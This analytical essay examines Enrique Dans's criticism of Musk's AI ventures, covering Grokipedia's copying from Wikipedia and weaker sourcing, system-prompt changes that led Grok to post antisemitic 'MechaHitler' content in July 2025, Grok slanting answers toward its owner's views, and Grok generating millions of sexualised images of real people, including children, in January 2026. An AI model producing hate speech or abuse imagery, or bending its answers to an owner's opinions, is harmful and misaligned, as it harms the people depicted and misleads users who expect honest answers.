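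Dans's 2025 column is mainly about dependence on OpenAI. He argues that customers and partners build on its models until leaving becomes expensive, and that eventually so many rely on the company that its collapse would damage the whole economy. He fears that people will accept another dominant firm with closed infrastructure instead of opening AI to the world.

Musk's first complaint against OpenAI also attacked its closed technology and its closeness to Microsoft. But Dans does not accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise. He even writes that it combined research with commercial services from its origins, which omits its years as a non-profit. His objection would be the same if OpenAI had always been a business, so he has no need to restore the charity. He wants AI to be regulated, but he also wants Europe and Spain to compete so that it comes from many suppliers.

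On 17 December 2025, after Time magazine chose the "architects of AI" as its people of the year, Dans criticized the choice in *No, esos no son los “arquitectos” de la inteligencia artificial*. He called it a symptom of how normal it has become for a few unelected executives to hold so much power. He thinks these executives benefit when people believe that AI advances by itself, because then nobody has to answer for it. He writes that AI is a choice made by particular people with particular interests, and is not inevitable. In 2016 he had written that technological development cannot be stopped, which is compatible with this view if a society can steer a technology that it cannot halt. The column also describes some influential leaders as unscrupulous terrorists, but it names no executive, so the description is not evidence of what Dans thinks of Musk.

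### Musk's companies

Dans applied the argument to Musk by name in *SpaceX ya no es una empresa espacial* (17 June 2026). xAI had bought X in 2025, and SpaceX had bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX had since gone public, raising 75 billion dollars in the largest stock market debut up to then. The company was worth more than two trillion dollars, and Musk became the first trillionaire.

Dans sees this as an unprecedented concentration of technological power. He expects the future of AI to depend on computing capacity, data and connectivity, and thinks SpaceX may come to control essential parts of all three. Its Starlink satellite network supplies connectivity, and it plans to supply computing from data centres in orbit. Dans does not say where the data would come from, but posts on X are an obvious candidate.

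Dans would find this concentration of power worrying even if the owner were a political moderate committed to democracy. He says Musk is no such person, and accuses him of spreading extremist messages and amplifying racist ones. The objection to concentrated power is the stronger of the two, because readers can accept it whatever they think of Musk's politics and it would apply equally to an heir or a buyer.

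Musk already controlled all three companies before the mergers, but combining them made it easier to use one business for the benefit of another. Money raised on the strength of rockets and satellites can pay for training Grok. Some of the power that Dans fears is still a forecast. He notes that much of the revenue in the boldest projections comes from businesses that barely exist, and that SpaceX depends heavily on Starship, a giant rocket that is not yet proven commercially.

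SpaceX also rents computing capacity to rival AI companies, which the column does not discuss. Judging by what he wrote about OpenAI, Dans would probably see this as another form of dependence, since a company that trains its models on a competitor's machines is vulnerable if the competitor raises the rent or ends the lease. But the arrangement also helps those rivals compete with Grok, using machines that xAI could have kept for itself. How much power it gives Musk depends on whether those rivals could find the same capacity elsewhere.

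### Does xAI spread power or concentrate it?

Musk can defend xAI with the argument he used for OpenAI, that a dominant laboratory needs a counterweight. Another developer with its own models gives customers one more choice and makes it harder for competitors to set terms. Dans should welcome that, since he writes in the SpaceX column that innovation flourishes with competition and a diversity of actors.

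xAI makes the market for AI models less concentrated, but it also adds to what Musk owns. Which effect matters more depends on how easily people can do without his companies' products. Someone who dislikes Grok can switch to another chatbot in a minute, whereas a remote region that relies on Starlink may have no comparable network to turn to. Dans's case is therefore much stronger for satellites and rockets than for AI models alone. It is somewhat stronger for AI models when Musk combines them with something people can't easily replace, as he did when he built Grok into X.

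Musk's defenders can also point to Grok-1. In March 2024, less than three weeks after suing OpenAI, Musk had xAI publish the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as Quartz reported. In *El imperio de las cajas negras descubre el miedo al código abierto* (July 2026), Dans praises Chinese developers for releasing open models that companies, universities and governments can download, modify and run on their own infrastructure. Grok-1 also allows this, and Musk can't take it back from anyone who has a copy, although its 314 billion parameters require hardware that few small organisations own.

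Grok-1 was not among the strongest models, and a company that is behind loses little by publishing its model. Dans makes a similar point about the American firms that defend open models, writing that each talks of universal principles while protecting its own balance sheet. He also suspects that giving away part of a technology can be the most effective way to control what others build on it. He does not mention xAI, but his reasoning fits a newcomer that needed developers and was suing its main rival for being closed.

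He would probably be lenient with Musk on distillation. In the same column he finds it hard to see how companies that trained their models on other people's texts and images can call it industrial espionage when someone learns from their models' answers. He was defending Chinese laboratories against complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic, but xAI could make the same argument.

One open release also does not commit xAI to another. OpenAI also promised openness when it began, and after three weeks of testimony no court has ruled on whether it had to keep those promises.

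## Grok and Grokipedia: an owner's influence over what an AI says

The owner of an AI company can also influence what its products tell people. Dans accuses Musk of using the encyclopedia Grokipedia to spread his own opinions. Musk says he is correcting other people's bias.

### Musk's case

Musk thinks the sources most people rely on lean to the left. Paoli (2025) reports in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source* that Musk has called Wikipedia woke and an extension of mainstream media propaganda. He promised that Grokipedia would "purge out the propaganda", according to *Elon Musk challenges Wikipedia with his own AI encyclopedia* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2025).

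He makes the same complaint about rival chatbots. Ara's *And you, what AI are you from?* (2026) describes one of his examples, from March 2026. A user asked Claude, the chatbot of xAI's competitor Anthropic, to define "white pride" in one word, and it answered "racism". For "black pride" it answered "empowerment". Ara finds the reasoning flimsy, and the example is weak. White supremacists have long used "white pride" as a slogan, so answers that describe how people use each phrase would differ without any political bias.

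Musk's general point is better than his example. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) interviews Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor, who says that "all models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences". If so, no chatbot is neutral, and a company may reasonably offer one with different leanings.

But Musk promises truthfulness as well as different leanings. He said that Grok 4, released in July 2025, would be "maximally truth-seeking", and he expects this quality to make xAI's AI safe too. A truth-seeking chatbot should sometimes embarrass its owner, and early versions of Grok did. Morris (2025), in *Is Elon Musk a good person?*, reports that Grok answered no to that question in January 2025, citing the spread of misinformation and labour practices at Musk's companies.

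### Dans on Grokipedia

In his Fast Company article of 4 November 2025, published eight days after Grokipedia's launch, Dans writes that the site copies vast sections of Wikipedia almost verbatim and rewrites others to reflect Musk's worldview, especially on climate change, immigration, and Musk's own life and companies. He also objects that an algorithm determines Grokipedia's content out of public view, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers argue in public and anyone can see who changed an article and why. He calls Grokipedia the antithesis of what makes Wikipedia good, a phrase also used in the 404 Media headline *Grokipedia Is the Antithesis of Everything That Makes Wikipedia Good*.

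Dans's most serious charge is that an owner can deliberately program an AI to misinform people, which adds to the usual worry that models misinform by accident because they make things up. He complains that Grokipedia's readers cannot know which facts someone has filtered or rewritten, or by what criteria, though he does not say that it gets every fact wrong.

Dans partly agrees with Musk about his competitors. He writes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also run opaque, centrally managed systems and hide their biases behind public relations, while Musk has made his explicit. He wants all such systems to disclose their sources and editorial processes, include several perspectives, and let people audit and dispute their output.

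### How much does Grokipedia copy?

The most thorough test of the copying claim comes from two researchers at Cornell Tech. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles between 28 and 30 October 2025, or 99.8% of the total, and compared them with the English Wikipedia articles of the same title. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a branch of Wikimedia, though he did this study independently.)

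They cut each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then matched passages between the two encyclopedias and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

About 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice crediting Wikipedia as the source. Their average similarity to Wikipedia was 0.90, against 0.77 for the rest. The method compares meaning, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of the words are the same. Two people writing independently about the same power station would also produce fairly similar passages, so 0.77 is hard to interpret without a score for independent articles.

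The identical passages are better evidence. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India copied a grammatical error from Wikipedia, "Commissioned on 1996", and did not credit the source. Dans had complained that Musk did only the minimum that Wikipedia's licence requires, in very small print. In this case xAI did not meet that minimum, because the licence allows copying only with attribution.

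The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact reached a similar conclusion from a much smaller selection. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, ran Grokipedia's article on "Monday" through a plagiarism checker and found a 96% match with Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's version listed 22 references and Grokipedia's had none.

Dans is therefore right that Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia, but Musk had not hidden it. Four days after the launch, Musk said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete".

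### Did Musk's opinions shape the rest?

Grokipedia differs most from Wikipedia on contested subjects. Triedman and Mantzarlis looked at 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia classes as controversial and found an average similarity to Wikipedia of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles. About 93% of the articles on controversial topics lacked the notice crediting Wikipedia, compared with 44% of all articles. The researchers suspect that xAI gave Grok different instructions for the two groups.

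The direction of some changes fits Dans's claim. Wikipedia's article on masculism cites many scholars who consider the movement anti-feminist or misogynist, while Grokipedia's says that the movement's core claims rest on verifiable statistics. Grokipedia's article on Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, stressed criticism of his record as chief prosecutor, including an accusation Musk had made. But these are a few striking cases, and Triedman and Mantzarlis call their sample of controversial articles far too small to be more than "evocative". Length may also explain part of the lower similarity. Grokipedia's articles are much longer, and similarity falls towards the end of an article, so a long rewrite would score lower whatever its politics.

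The difference in sources is clearer. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of 880 websites whose reliability they have often discussed, and the researchers used it to classify the citations in both encyclopedias. The Wikipedia figures in the last two rows cover its controversial articles and come from Mantzarlis, whom DiResta quotes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
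|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Controversial articles citing a "generally unreliable" source | 53% | 85.5% |
| Controversial articles citing a blacklisted source | 2.0% | 21.7% |

The researchers repeated the comparison with reliability scores that combine several outside ratings, since Musk could object that Grokipedia is bound to do worse by a list that Wikipedia's editors wrote. The result was much the same. Sites with very low scores made up three times as large a share of citations in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, though still only 0.03%. They include the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, which Grokipedia cited 42 times and Wikipedia never cited. Most citations in both encyclopedias go to sites that neither the list nor the scores cover.

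Grokipedia cited more than a thousand conversations with Grok as sources. A passage on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cited one in which a user had asked the chatbot to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's reply included a warning that some of the dirt was speculative, but a claim from the reply still appeared in the first section of the article. A user with a grudge could in principle influence an article by asking Grok a leading question.

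Tuquero found plainer errors. Grok had added to the article on the singer Feist that her father died in May 2021, citing a magazine's 2017 ranking of Canadian rock songs. There is no reason to suspect a political motive for that error. A program that searches the open web for "more context" and selects sources badly will make such mistakes on every subject, and some of the slant in political articles may have the same cause.

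The two studies show that Grokipedia derives from Wikipedia and uses weaker sources, but not that Musk chose what any particular article says. Dans goes further and calls the misinformation intentional. He cites no instruction from Musk, and describes the idea that the project starts from editorialising commands as an "intuition". His suspicion is reasonable, given Musk's stated purpose and Grokipedia's handling of controversial topics. The studies also describe Grokipedia as it was in its first weeks. By mid-January 2026 it had more than six million articles, according to EDMO's *Elon Musk’s latest move*.

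### Is Wikipedia any better?

Musk's defenders can reply that Wikipedia is biased too. *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* (McGrady, 2025) notes that right-wing media had criticised Wikipedia for years before Grokipedia existed. Winsome Marketing mentions that Republican lawmakers began an investigation in August 2025 into alleged manipulation of Wikipedia's editing. Wikipedia's editors decide which newspapers count as reliable, and those decisions affect thousands of articles. Even Triedman and Mantzarlis think that Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States may be too harsh on the internet.

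Dans calls Wikipedia's imperfections "human, visible, and correctable", and does not claim that it is neutral. Grokipedia mostly lacks the last two qualities. His phrase "a single, unchallengeable version of knowledge" is too strong, because registered users can suggest changes to Grokipedia. But Tuquero could not find out whether a person or Grok decides on suggestions, or how. According to Triedman and Mantzarlis, the articles adapted from Wikipedia included a log of Grok's edits to the original text. The rest had no log, and they included nearly all the controversial articles, where readers have most reason to want one.

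Conservative editors who keep losing votes may find little comfort in Wikipedia's openness, but they can show outsiders the argument and the vote, as Wikipedia's critics regularly do. Bias in Wikipedia is a good reason to want a second encyclopedia, though it does not make Musk's more accurate.

### The posts of July 2025

Grok's history offers more direct evidence of how an owner can steer an AI. The quickest way is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot before any user writes to it. A company can do this in minutes, without retraining the model.

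In the weeks before July 2025, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Users soon accused Grok of shifting to the right, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on 8 July in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. That day, Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. It named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with the problem and called itself "MechaHitler".

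The order of events suggests that the line about politically incorrect claims was to blame, but xAI blamed other lines. In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2025), the company says it ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see which made a difference. It says that an instruction describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others telling it to match the tone of a post and reply like a human, led Grok to reinforce whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech.

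This agrees with Musk's comment that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Tests also support it, although xAI was investigating itself. But mirroring does not obviously explain the remark about surnames. Czopek reports that it followed a post in which a troll using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a flood "future fascists". The post was vile but not antisemitic, so Grok must have got the antisemitism from its training or from somewhere else in the thread. The first line that xAI blamed also closely resembles the one that outsiders suspected. Both encouraged Grok to offend the politically correct, and because xAI wrote both, which one did more damage hardly affects its responsibility.

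xAI took Grok offline for a time, and the posts disappeared. Grok 4 replaced the older version the next day, as Musk had already planned. Nothing suggests that he wanted his chatbot to praise Hitler. He wanted it to be less progressive and got something he then had to clean up, so his power over Grok was real but clumsy.

Czopek describes two earlier incidents in which someone inside xAI had changed Grok's instructions. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok was instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An engineer at xAI blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI and said that Musk was not involved. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk had promoted, in answers about baseball and taxes. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" and promised to publish Grok's system prompts and review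 changes to them. Outsiders could therefore read the new instructions in July, which made Grok more transparent than the black box Dans describes.

However, a prompt does not reveal everything. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) found that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's positions before it answered, for example when a reporter asked whether people should colonise Mars. A New York Times analysis, summarised by RedUsers, compared versions of Grok from May to July 2025 and found that it had moved markedly towards Musk's opinions on politics and the economy, but much less on social questions. The analysis is better evidence for Dans's general claim than anything in his article, because it compares the same chatbot before and after its owner intervened.

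Dans himself seems not to have written about Grok's launch in 2023 or the posts of July 2025.

### The images of January 2026

Six months later, Grok caused a larger scandal, this time with pictures. X users could upload a photograph of someone and tell Grok to show the person in underwear or a sexual pose. Grok then published the result on X, as Fedorczyk explains in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*. The requests multiplied in late December 2025.

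Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number of sexualised images of women alone at 1.8 million or more. They rely on two separate estimates from X's data, one by the New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group's total is higher, at more than 3 million images in 11 days, or about three every second, including about 23,000 of children. Gobierno de España's *Informe técnico sobre la posible responsabilidad penal* repeats that total in February 2026, but its summary wrongly describes the images as nudes. The estimate covers sexualised images, and many of the requests were for bikinis.

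Musk first put the responsibility on users, saying on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also denied that Grok made sexual images of minors, according to Zol FM's *Elon Musk niega que Grok genere imágenes sexuales de menores*. The estimate of 23,000 contradicts him, unless he meant only fully explicit images.

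xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers, as AP News' *Musk’s Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash* reported on 9 January 2026. Fedorczyk objects that this treated abuse as a premium service. Zol FM's *Países prohíben Grok por permitir creación de imágenes sexuales con IA* reports that X went further after Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines banned Grok. X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and said it would block the creation of such images in countries where they are illegal.

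Britain and California opened investigations, as did the European Commission under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's inquiry was still under way in mid-February 2026, with no known decision since.

Musk was right that people had asked for every one of these images. But Fedorczyk points out that Grok had fewer safeguards than other AI assistants from the start and that earlier victims had complained. xAI announced restrictions within days once governments insisted, so it could presumably have introduced them sooner.

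### Dans on fines and bans

Four months before the scandal, Dans had opposed a Spanish government plan to tackle fake images by fining companies up to 35 million euros, or 7% of worldwide revenue, if they failed to label AI-generated content properly. In *Multas millonarias por deepfakes*, Dans (2025) calls the aim commendable but doubts that the law would work. Anyone can remove a label, he argues, and a Spanish fine is unlikely to reach someone who spreads a fake from a server abroad. He also thinks start-ups would struggle to pay for compliance, while large platforms would cope. He prefers digital education, media literacy, transparent platforms and international cooperation.

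The Grok images support part of his argument. A label would not have helped a woman whose photograph Grok had edited to make her appear undressed, because the humiliation does not depend on anyone believing the picture is real. But his own remedies would not have helped her much either, because media literacy protects people from being deceived and hardly anyone on X was.

Dans's argument that fines are limited by borders while "technology does not understand borders" fits this case badly. It may be true of an anonymous forger, but the company that made these images also published them, has customers all over Europe and can switch features off country by country, as X promised to do.

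By early 2026 Dans was asking for much tougher measures, though on other grounds. In December he had called for "more institutions capable of setting limits" to the power of AI companies. On 3 February Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced that executives would be legally liable for offences on their platforms and that manipulating algorithms would become a crime. Musk called him a tyrant in response, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Spanish PM a 'Tyrant' and 'Traitor' for Investigating Grok*. In an interview published on 5 February, Dans said that the government's approach fell short and that the government should ban social networks for everybody.

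He meant that most networks break European privacy law by spying on their users to sell advertising. He pursued the idea in *¿Podría España prohibir redes sociales que basan su modelo de negocio*, a column of 11 February. This fits his column on fines, because a ban on surveillance would hit giants like Meta, while labelling rules would burden small firms. But a privacy law would do little about his complaint against X, which he puts on his blacklist in the interview "not for spying" but for brazenly editorialising its content. He does not mention Grok or its images, although the scandal was only weeks old and Spain was investigating it.

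### Grok at the end of 2026

Musk has begun to use competitors' models in Grok Bot, an app released in August 2026 whose agents carry out tasks for users. At first the app ran only on his company's own AI. According to Constantin's *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (2026), he announced on 7 October that it would use the best model for each task, including Claude Opus 5.5 and the image and music generators Midjourney and Suno. Six months earlier he had called Claude "evil", according to Qué!'s *Elon Musk dobla el brazo y Grok Claude entra en Grok Bot* (2026).

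This complicates Dans's description of Musk's AI as a machine for amplifying one person's convictions. Anthropic trained Claude, and Musk cannot retrain it to agree with him. But he can choose which questions go to which model, and whoever runs such an app can add instructions. Musk did not say which tasks would go to outside models. His announcement concerned an app that does jobs for people, where a wrong answer quickly loses him customers. He did not mention Grokipedia or the chatbot that answers political questions on X.
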